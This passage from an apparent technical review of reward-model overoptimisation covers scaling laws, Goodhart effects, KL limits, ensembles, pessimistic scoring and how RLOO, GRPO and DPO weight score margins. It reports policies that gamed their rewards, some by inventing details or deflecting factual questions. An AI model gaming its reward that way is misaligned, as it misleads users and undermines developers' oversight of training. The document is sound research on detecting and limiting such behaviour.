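The gain from best-of-n peaks where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β). Its height there is α²/(4β), and it returns to zero at twice that distance. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, d is about 3.2 and the gain has fallen only from 1.25 to 1.16. KL divergence grows so slowly with n that best-of-n rarely gets far past its peak.

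For PPO, the slope is α − β − β log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the height is β × d, and the gain falls back to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The location of the peak is much more sensitive to β for PPO than for best-of-n. If α/β is 3 and a better reward model cuts β by a fifth, the PPO peak moves from a KL divergence of 55 nats to about 245 nats, while the KL divergence at the best-of-n peak grows by a factor of only 1.6.

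Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). The evidence for the PPO formula is weaker. They chose it after several alternatives fitted or extrapolated worse, and it can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" interprets the two constants using variants of Goodhart's law. In the Gaussian model, the quality gain from best-of-n is roughly proportional to d, so noise lowers α and leaves β at zero. The paper attributes β mostly to extremal errors, which is plausible, but it does not test this directly. For best-of-n, "extremal" means only that the selected outputs are rarer, since every candidate comes from the same policy that wrote the reward model's training data. The 90,000 training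 pairs contain up to 180,000 outputs, of which only about 180 would be in the top 0.1% for their prompts, so a reward model has few examples of the kind of output that best-of-1,000 selects.

The gold score rises and falls smoothly only when averaged over many prompts. On a single prompt it can move unevenly, as it did for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy was a reward model with 12 million parameters. With 10 samples, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it returned a sentence about a tornado, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it returned a sentence about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. This was higher than the gold score for "A sponge", even though that is the correct answer.

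### What moves the peak?

Larger reward models helped. For best-of-n, both α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every size, and only β shrank as the reward models grew. They left out two even smaller reward models, which had accuracy close to chance and did not fit the trend.

More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times gave no better gold score than training on them once, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a much better result.

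A larger policy made surprisingly little difference. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence for predictions about current policies.

A KL penalty also didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance from the initial policy. It made training settle at a smaller distance, which had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

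KL divergence can't be used to compare methods, because PPO needed far more of it than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. In a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

Developers can also collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model along the way. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the PPO formula gives

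R = d × (α − β log d + β log k).

Each doubling of k adds the same amount, so going from one reward model to two helps as much as going from eight to sixteen. Gao and colleagues did not test this calculation, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances can be added together. The pattern agrees with a later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which reports that retraining slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. The survey also reports that DPO and related methods get worse at high KL divergence, although they train no separate reward model.

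### How far can a given amount of preference data go?

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use, they argue that the best achievable gain grows like

√(min(log M, K)).

The gain in true quality is limited by the amount of data guiding the optimisation or by how far the policy can move, whichever is smaller. Increasing only the other does not help.

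Their theory treats training as picking one item from a large collection. Each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The part with K comes from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average under the new policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. If f is t times the reward minus its mean, the Gaussian assumption gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side has its minimum, σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. Since √K is Gao and colleagues' d, this is the straight-line rise at the start of the best-of-n curve.

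The term containing M comes from counting responses. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and they give no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the data gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the responses in the data are relevant to the prompt. Even if their rewards were known exactly, the policy could do no better than pick the best one. The largest of N Gaussian values is about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so setting N = 2pM limits the average gain to about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

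Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get within a constant factor of this limit. The policy chooses about √(2M) responses, compares every pair to get a complete ranking, and picks the best response that is relevant to the prompt. If the labels are noisy, ranking the responses by their share of wins works almost as well once there are enough responses.

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the gold labels. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. Reweighting the samples to imitate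 KL-penalised training gave similar results. The fit was somewhat looser, at about 95% to 96%, when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

Returns clearly diminish quickly, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variation, practically the same as a line in √(log M), and the two fits could be told apart only for the larger proxies. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered a thousand. The improvement could therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons.

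They advise letting K grow only as fast as log(pM). For best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons then justify about ten times as many samples, which raises K by 2.3 nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the advice limits how fast K should grow but doesn't say how large it can be. With 300,000 comparisons, the formula's data limit is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001.

Aouad and colleagues' theorem sets a ceiling but does not predict a fall in true quality, although they say that a developer who exceeds this budget risks over-optimisation. In their construction, the proxy equals the expected gold reward given the data, so optimising it further never lowers the gold reward on average. Their experiments fit only the height of each peak, with the best n chosen by gold reward, so they don't test whether the peak moves outwards like log M or how quickly quality drops beyond it.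 Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies, and they leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Curves that don't rise and fall

Optimising an imperfect score doesn't have to make true quality peak and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four possible patterns from earlier work on best-of-n and similar methods: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

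The legal-reasoning model seems to have declined immediately. At three early checkpoints, its accuracy on 84 held-out examples went from 50% to 44% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at the third checkpoint was only about 0.007, so staying close to the starting policy did not prevent the decline. Each accuracy figure has a margin of about 10 points, but the final comparison is not in doubt, because training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones.

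*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) reports that gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing during reinforcement learning against two proxy reward models, although between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in gold reward. If the units are comparable, scores with Gaussian noise and an accuracy of 70% to 78% would produce the same shares. But the errors were not random. One proxy rewarded confident, specific claims and the other rewarded displays of diligence. The policies learned either to invent details about things that don't exist or to deflect factual questions. The share of the gain that is real can therefore match what random noise would produce even while the policy is learning a systematic fault.

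### Can accuracy tell us where the peak is?

Accuracy on the starting policy's own outputs describes the very beginning of the curve. It measures how often the higher-scoring of two random outputs is the better one, which is also how often best-of-2 sampling picks the better output. Best-of-2 is only 0.19 nats from the starting policy. A peak several nats away depends on the small share of outputs with the very highest scores, which seldom appear in a random pair.

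For best-of-n we can make this precise. Rank the policy's outputs by score, with u running from 0 to 1, and let q(u) be the average quality of outputs at rank u. The average quality from best-of-n is then

average of q(u), weighted by n × u^(n−1),

and the weight moves towards u = 1 as n grows. Quality can fall only if q(u) is lower somewhere near the top of the ranking than it is below.

Suppose a score ranks outputs perfectly, with quality rising evenly from 0 to 1, except that a small share of worthless outputs gets the highest scores. This might happen if the reward model overrated outputs containing one unusual phrase.

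| Share of worthless outputs at the top | Accuracy on random pairs | Quality of a single draw | Best n | Quality at best n | Worse than a single draw from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 0.45 | 4 | 0.62 | n = 14 |
| 1% | 98% | 0.49 | 9 or 10 | 0.81 | n = 69 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.50 | 31 | 0.94 | n = 693 |

The most accurate score here would get about one pair wrong in a test of 500, yet increasing n beyond 31 in best-of-n sampling makes its results worse. More optimisation always improves the results of the score with 65% accuracy and Gaussian noise.

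*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar simulation, in which the proxy equalled the true reward except on the highest-ranked responses. The true reward from best-of-n eventually fell, even when the two rewards differed on only the top 5% of 60,000 responses. In that case, a method that selects less greedily gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards.

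*Whether or Where?* (2026) concludes that developers should measure how well scores match quality at the top of the ranking, in addition to accuracy. That match determines whether true quality will decline under best-of-n sampling, and the position of the faults in the ranking determines roughly at what n it does. In the paper's analysis of data from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, the faults were concentrated in code generation, so a number of samples that is safe for one kind of task may be too many for another.

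Policy gradient is harder to predict because training may make very rare outputs common, and no practical number of samples from the starting policy would show how the score behaves on those outputs.

Accuracy can still be a useful guide when comparing similar reward models. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of size or amount of training data, and they found weak evidence for this in the gold scores at n = 1,000. These models shared an architecture and a source of labels, so a lower loss probably meant fewer errors of every kind, including those at the top of the ranking.

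## Can any level of accuracy guarantee a good result?

No accuracy that anyone could realistically measure guarantees a good result if the policy can move without limit from its starting point. A single misranked output can determine where optimisation ends, however rarely the starting policy produces it. Guarantees exist under extra assumptions about how large the errors are, where they occur, or how far the policy can move.

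### One bad output in a million

Suppose one possible answer to a prompt, z, is harmful, and the starting policy gives it one time in a million. The learned score ranks all the other answers correctly but puts z at the top. About two in every million pairs of independently drawn answers include z, so the score is 99.9998% accurate on the starting policy's outputs. The policy that maximises the score gives z every time, even though a tester would need about 350,000 pairs from the starting policy to have an even chance of seeing z.

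A limit on KL divergence helps. If p is the starting probability of z, the cheapest way to raise it to q is to scale all the other answers down equally, which costs

KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

| Share of answers that are z | Minimum KL from the start, in nats |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 6.2 |
| 100% | 13.8 |

A budget of 1 nat therefore limits z to just under 10% of answers. That rate may be tolerable if z is merely irrelevant, but not if it is dangerous medical advice.

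Making the mistake rarer helps surprisingly little. For a budget of K nats, the formula implies that q is at most (K + log 2)/log(1/p). With K = 1, this cap is 12% when p is one in a million and 6% when p is one in a trillion.

A KL penalty is less reliable than a fixed budget, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. If z scores 1 and every other answer scores very close to 0, the optimal policy gives z about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.05. Raising z's score to 2 with β at 0.1 has the same effect as halving β. An accuracy test can't distinguish a score of 1 from a score of 2 here, since z ranks first either way.

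### How small would the error have to be?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error in the score guarantees low regret. Expected error is averaged over a data distribution, and regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one. But they also prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret, and that similar problems persist when regularisation keeps the policy near its starting point.

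These results are compatible because "sufficiently low" depends on the data distribution. Suppose every answer to a single prompt has a probability of at least p_min in the data. If the average absolute error is ε, no single score can be wrong by more than ε/p_min, so the top-scoring answer is at most 2ε/p_min worse than the best one. If p_min is one in a million, guaranteeing that this regret stays below 0.1 requires an average error below 0.00000005. For real text, where an exact paragraph might have a probability of 10^(−100), the required error is too small to achieve in practice.

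We can do the same calculation for accuracy. Two answers that each have probability p_min appear together in a fraction 2p_min² of pairs, so an error rate below that would mean that the score misranks no pair. In this example the threshold is two errors in a trillion pairs, and confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 trillion pairs without a mistake. If the data exclude some answers, even perfect accuracy on the data doesn't show whether the score ranks those answers correctly.

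### Why a perfect ranking can still be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose a stronger requirement than a good optimum. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy within a specified set raises the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Whether a proxy meets this definition depends heavily on the size of that set.

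Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed list of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. The first proxy becomes hackable too if the robot may act at random. Switching from always cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

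The general theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all small changes to its probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically, unless one of them gives every policy the same value. For a language model that writes complete answers, the proxy must therefore equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number that is the same for every prompt, plus a constant that may differ between prompts.

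Even perfect discrimination accuracy does not guarantee a good result. Suppose answers A, B and C have gold rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy rewards of 2, 0.1 and 0, so the proxy ranks them perfectly. A policy that always gives B has a gold reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.1. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has 0.8 on both. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward, although further optimisation would lead to A, the best answer.

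The problem remains if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic, because those sets also contain open sets. With a finite set of policies, such as ten finished checkpoints, there is usually some unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fills a gap in this second theorem by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line, as they would if they differed only in how often they gave A instead of C. The theorem doesn't imply that a given learned score is one of the unhackable proxies.

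Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), call the definition clearly too restrictive. Skalse and colleagues also say that it may be too strict, since it counts a reversal between two policies even if training would never visit either. They stress that a hackable reward does not necessarily lead to hacking. The theorem shows that we can't expect a learned score to be safe for every possible path through policy space, but not how likely a harmful path is.

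### When a small KL divergence doesn't help

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies whether a KL penalty can prevent damage from very large errors. It models the score as true quality plus error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, so very large values are rare but not negligible. The paper proves that if the starting policy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score, there is a policy that reaches it with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

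The proof works by moving a little probability onto outputs with enormous scores. Suppose that a score exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. Raising their share to 1% adds about 15 points to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the share of scores above one million from one in 10^18 to one in 100,000 also adds about 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the high scores are due to error and true quality is not heavy-tailed, average quality hardly changes. With an exponential tail, e^(−x), raising the share of scores above 1,000 to 1% adds about 10 points, but the divergence is 9.9 nats.

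This theorem doesn't need the error to be independent of true quality, but the reassuring counterpart does. If error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without limit. The penalised optimum multiplies each output's probability by e^(score/β), which splits into one factor for quality and one for error. When the two are independent, the error factor can't pull quality down. (For an optimum to exist at every β, the tails must be thinner than any exponential, as Gaussian tails are.)

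Even an error that averages zero at every level of quality does not guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. If we keep only outputs that score above 1, their average quality is about 0.74. If we raise the threshold to 3, it falls to about 0.34, because most of the selected outputs are mediocre ones with large positive errors. As the threshold keeps rising, average quality tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because the better mediocre outputs need smaller errors to pass. Their point still holds, since stronger selection does not raise average quality without limit.

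Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores on 16,000 outputs from Llama-7B-chat looked approximately Gaussian, but the larger model's scores on random strings were less clearly so. They also searched for high-scoring strings and found one that would raise a policy's average score by only 0.026 points if the policy produced it 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 13 nats. These results are good evidence that the models' scores don't have the kind of tail that makes a KL penalty useless, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible text. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the declines in gold reward seen by Gao and colleagues came from errors that depend on quality.

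Developers can remove heavy tails by capping the score. But a cap doesn't help with z in the first example, which causes trouble with a score of only 1.

### Optimal policies and actual training runs

These theorems describe policies that are optimal, or that merely exist. A training run of limited length may never reach them. Shang and colleagues, whose work on harmless errors came up earlier, compare two runs from the same starting policy, one on the proxy and one on the gold reward. Suppose that the rewards differ only on a set of outputs Z. The two policies stay within a total variation distance of ε up to time T if

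π₀(Z) ≤ 2ε / (Δ × e^(10B²T)).

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outputs. Δ is the largest error, B is the length of the longest feature vector, and T is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps. With Δ = 2, B = 1 and ε = 1%, errors on one output in a million are guaranteed to be harmless up to T = 0.92. Each increase of 1 in T divides the permitted probability of errors by about 22,000.

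The safe period can be much longer. If each answer has its own logit, and z scores 1 while every other answer scores 0, the logit of z initially grows by about one millionth per unit of time. z then takes on the order of a million units to become common, compared with about ten for an equally high-scoring answer that starts with a probability of 10%. The score can therefore be safe for an ordinary training run even though fully optimizing it would be disastrous.

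This result makes the same simplifications as the rest of their theory. In a real model, a fault can spread through similar outputs. For example, if the score overrates any answer that claims expert approval, the policy may learn to make such claims from mild, fairly common versions, and later make them in ways that the starting policy almost never did. The theorem also requires all the errors to be on rare outputs, while most learned scores make many errors on common ones too.

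### KL limits and early stopping

A sufficiently tight KL limit prevents a large loss, even if the score is useless. If gold rewards lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy within K nats of the starting policy can't lose more than √(K/2) in average gold reward. A limit of 0.02 nats therefore caps the loss at 0.1. It also caps any gain at 0.1, because it works by keeping the policy from changing much.

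The bound applies to the KL divergence over whole answers, but training software often reports the divergence per token. At 0.007 nats per token, the divergence over a 300-token answer is 2.1 nats. The legal-reasoning model described earlier lost 17 points of accuracy at a reported divergence of about 0.007. If that figure covered whole answers, the bound would allow a loss of only about 6 points, so it might have been a per-token figure. Sampling error or a different way of generating answers during evaluation could also have contributed to the discrepancy.

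With a larger budget, safety depends on bad high-scoring outputs being rare enough under the starting policy. Early stopping depends on a similar assumption about the length of training. With either method, the proxy reward can't show where to stop, because it keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked. Developers need fresh judgements of the trained policy's outputs to find the peak, and accuracy measured before training can't replace them.

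### Reward-model ensembles

Another approach is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. This works best if the models make different mistakes. If five models each have a 1% chance of overrating a particular bad answer, and their errors are independent, all five will overrate it only once in ten billion cases. But if they learned the same bias from the same labels, taking the lowest score hardly helps. We can't tell which case applies from their individual accuracies, because five models with 85% accuracy could all misrank the same 15% of pairs.

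Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, used that ensemble method as a baseline in an RLHF experiment where a 70-million-parameter model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. The ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the starting policy. This is a single comparison with a very weak proxy, so it doesn't show how much an ensemble of strong reward models would help.

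### Pessimism about unfamiliar outputs

If accuracy is high on typical outputs, a natural remedy is to distrust the score on unusual ones. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicts poorly, they take this as a sign that the answer is unfamiliar, and select answers using

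adjusted score = r(x, y) − λ × (prediction error).

They tested this with best-of-n on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with n up to 512. The prediction network was trained only on answers to grade-school maths problems from the training part of GSM8K. Each cell in the table gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by accuracy at n = 512.

| Test set | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both |
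|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline on GSM8K and BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder sets, using the penalty alone worked better than combining it with the reward model. Familiarity was a useful signal of quality there, perhaps partly because familiar answers followed the required format. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

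A more powerful prediction network reproduced the features better but usually selected worse answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that it also learned to predict unusual answers well, so its prediction error no longer showed which answers were unusual. Developers therefore have to find the right amount of prediction error by testing how good the selected answers are.

Pessimism is meant to keep selection among typical outputs, so it comes closer than a KL limit to making accuracy on those outputs relevant. Some theory supports this approach. According to Aouad and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues proved in 2023 that with linear rewards, training on the plain fitted reward can fail where a pessimistic version succeeds, provided the data satisfy a coverage condition. Yu and colleagues also prove that pessimism has an advantage over ordinary best-of-n in a simplified linear setting.

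But familiar outputs can have wrong scores too, and the adjustment penalizes good but unusual answers. Yu and colleagues also tested the adjusted score only for selecting outputs. If developers trained a policy on it, the prediction error would become part of the proxy reward, and the policy might learn to produce bad outputs with low prediction error.

### Optimising for the worst possible reward

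Liu, Sun and Zheng assume that we know the correlation r between proxy and true reward under the starting policy. They then train for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. If both rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the starting policy, and a is the new policy's average proxy reward, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ r × a − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − a²).

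Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the starting policy's average of (new probability / old probability − 1)², so it gives large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more weight than KL divergence does. For a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million answer z, χ² is about a million. If z has a proxy reward of 5, the bound allows a loss of about 40 standard deviations even with a correlation of 0.999.

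The bound guarantees an improvement exactly when a² > (1 − r²) × χ². For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the scores are Gaussian, the correlation must be above 0.42 for n = 4, above 0.76 for n = 16 and above 0.93 for n = 100. Accuracy alone can't provide this guarantee, which requires a higher correlation as optimisation gets stronger.

Its assumptions are demanding, though. The new policy must never give an output that the starting policy never gives. Developers must also know the correlation, which they can't calculate from accuracy. In the example with z, accuracy is 99.9998% however harmful z is, but a low enough true reward for z can make the correlation negative.

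Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values of r in each of five environments (traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring, a tomato-watering game and RLHF) and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9, and they say there is currently no principled way to choose the best value. Their method usually had better worst-case results than the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, with competitive true rewards. The better worst-case results are less surprising because the method optimises worst-case return. Some policies visited situations that the starting policy never did, where the guarantee does not apply. Liu, Sun and Zheng left those cases out of the averages and reported how common they were.

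### Relabelling fresh outputs

Developers can also draw outputs from the current policy during training, have people judge them, and retrain the score. A batch of 1,000 outputs from the starting policy would have a 0.1% chance of including z. Once z makes up 1% of outputs, a batch of the same size would include about ten examples. Judging new outputs during training can therefore catch a fault that no reasonable test before training would find, as long as the policy changes slowly enough between batches.

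It also depends on whether labellers recognise that z is bad, and whether retraining corrects z's score without pushing another bad output to the top. The evidence on retraining in stages, described earlier, is limited.

Fresh labels make accuracy more informative because they measure it on the policy's current outputs, but the score may still become less accurate after the next stage of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a narrower guarantee. Under its assumptions, a proxy corrected with feedback is unhackable relative to only two policies, the reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the corrected proxy. That comparison is enough for a developer who only wants training not to make the policy worse. But the second policy depends on the corrected proxy, so an accuracy test on existing outputs can't establish the guarantee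 in advance.

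## Do score margins weight the training signal sensibly?

Ranking mistakes would do less harm if training gave them little weight, and arguably it does so automatically. In policy gradient training, the gap between two answers' scores affects how strongly training favours one over the other. If the learned score puts answers of similar quality close together and clearly different ones far apart, doubtful comparisons get little weight, and developers don't need a separate measure of confidence.

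The Bradley-Terry model gives the argument some support. At a margin of 0.1, it predicts that 52.5% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer and 47.5% the other, a net vote of 5%. At a margin of 3, the net vote is about 91%. A pair with a very small margin should therefore have little influence on training. Whether this happens depends on how the training algorithm uses the margin and on what a large margin indicates about quality.

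### How RLOO, GRPO and DPO use the margin

The argument fits RLOO best. Suppose the policy writes two answers with scores r₁ and r₂, and let g₁ and g₂ be their gradient terms ∇ log π(y | x). Each answer's baseline is the other answer's score, so the advantages are r₁ − r₂ and r₂ − r₁. The average update is

½ [(r₁ − r₂) g₁ + (r₂ − r₁) g₂] = ½ (r₁ − r₂)(g₁ − g₂),

which is half the margin times the difference between the gradient terms. With more than two answers, the RLOO update is the average of this expression over all pairs. In the egg question, the pair A and D (margin 3) therefore gets three times the weight of the pair A and B (margin 1).

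GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, the standard deviation is half the gap between the scores, so the advantages are exactly +1 and −1 whenever the scores differ. (Software that uses the n − 1 formula always gives +0.71 and −0.71 instead.) The size of the margin therefore doesn't affect the update, and scores of 2.00 and 1.99 lead to the same update as scores of 2 and −1.

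In larger groups, rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the score gaps within a prompt but removes differences in scale between prompts. The four egg scores become advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and would even if we divided all the scores by 1,000. This helps when low reward variance would otherwise stall training, but it also gives a prompt whose answers differ only by noise as much influence as one whose answers really differ. Rescaling also limits the effect of extreme scores. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.6, however high the best answer scores.

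DPO never sees the learned score's margin, only which answer came first. Its gradient gives each pair a weight of

β × σ(−z),

where z, the policy's own implicit margin, is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. At the start, π equals π₀ and z is zero, so every pair has a weight of β/2. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, point out that the gap between two answers' ratings therefore has no effect on the initial weight. Later, a pair that the policy already separates well (z = 2) has a weight of 0.12β, and a pair on which the policy leans against the label (z = −2) has 0.88β. If the label is wrong, the pair gains influence as the policy learns better from the others.

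Human labels would partly make up for this. If 100 people compared two nearly equal answers, their votes would split about 52 to 48, and most of the training signal would cancel out. A learned score gives the pair the same label every time, so the signal doesn't cancel out.

### What a large margin has to mean

Even in RLOO, weighting by the margin makes sense only if larger margins go with larger differences in quality. Let D(m) be the average difference in true quality, measured by gold reward, between two answers whose scores differ by m. If we hold the average squared weight of the pairs fixed, the weights that raise gold reward most are proportional to D(m). RLOO's weights are proportional to m, so they are ideal if D(m) is a straight line through zero, and still reasonable if D(m) rises steadily. This relationship has to hold for pairs that the policy itself writes, and continue to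 hold as the policy changes.

The Gaussian model from earlier meets the condition exactly, with D(m) = ρ²m, so the weights are right even when the noise reduces accuracy to 65%. Accuracy does not test the condition, because its calculation does not use the size of the margin.

The average of margin times true difference is the quantity that matters at the start of training. Half of this average is the covariance between the learned score and the gold reward. This covariance is the rate at which the KL-penalised optimum's average gold reward begins to rise as 1/β increases from zero.

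An example shows how far this can depart from accuracy. Suppose the policy writes two answers to each of 100 prompts, and one answer in every pair is better by exactly one point of gold reward. Two learned scores each rank 70 pairs correctly, with the answers scored 0.2 apart in half the pairs and 2 apart in the other half. The scores differ only in which 30 pairs they misrank.

| | Mistakes at small margins | Mistakes at large margins |
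|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Pairs 0.2 apart | 20 right, 30 wrong | 50 right, 0 wrong |
| Pairs 2 apart | 50 right, 0 wrong | 20 right, 30 wrong |
| Net push towards better answers, weighted by margin | +0.98 per pair | −0.10 per pair |
| Net push with equal weights | +0.40 per pair | +0.40 per pair |

For the score with mistakes at large margins, the margin-weighted sum is 50 × 0.2 + 20 × 2 − 30 × 2 = −10, or −0.10 per pair. RLOO would begin by making the policy worse, although the score is right 70% of the time. Two-sample GRPO and the first step of DPO weight all pairs equally, so they would treat the two scores alike. Ignoring the margin protects training from misleading margins but wastes informative ones. (The example assumes that every pair has an equally strong gradient and that learning from one pair doesn't affect the others.)

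### Agreement and importance

A reward model trained on choices learns how predictably people prefer one answer, which is not quite the same as how much better that answer is. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise level q:

P(A beats B) = σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / q ).

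Doubling both the quality gap and q leaves every choice probability unchanged, so choices alone can't show how large either one is. Nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, while doctors may split over two treatment plans with very different consequences. An ordinary reward model would give the spelling pair a larger score margin than the treatment pair.

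Annotators can also state how strongly they prefer an answer. Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stated strength predicts agreement between annotators in HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences. They withheld one annotator's vote on a pair and kept the case only if the remaining annotators all preferred the same answer. When the remaining annotators' average strength was at most 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 3, the withheld vote agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When it was at least 2.5, the withheld vote agreed in all 2,065 cases. Stated strength therefore predicts agreement, but the test provides little evidence about the most contested pairs because it left out every case in which the remaining annotators disagreed. It also doesn't show that a strength of 3 means three times the difference in quality of a strength of 1.

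Calibration tests also measure only how often an answer wins, not by how much. This may be one reason Wen and colleagues found that calibration error hardly predicted training results. A more direct test would group pairs of the policy's own answers by score margin, have people grade how much better one answer is than the other, and repeat this on later checkpoints.

### Why a flaw can have the largest margin

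Score margins are most likely to weight the training signal badly on the answers that training favours. An answer with an exploitable flaw, meaning an error that raises its score a lot, tends to outscore ordinary answers by a wide margin. Training also removes poor answers, so the remaining ones differ less in real quality.

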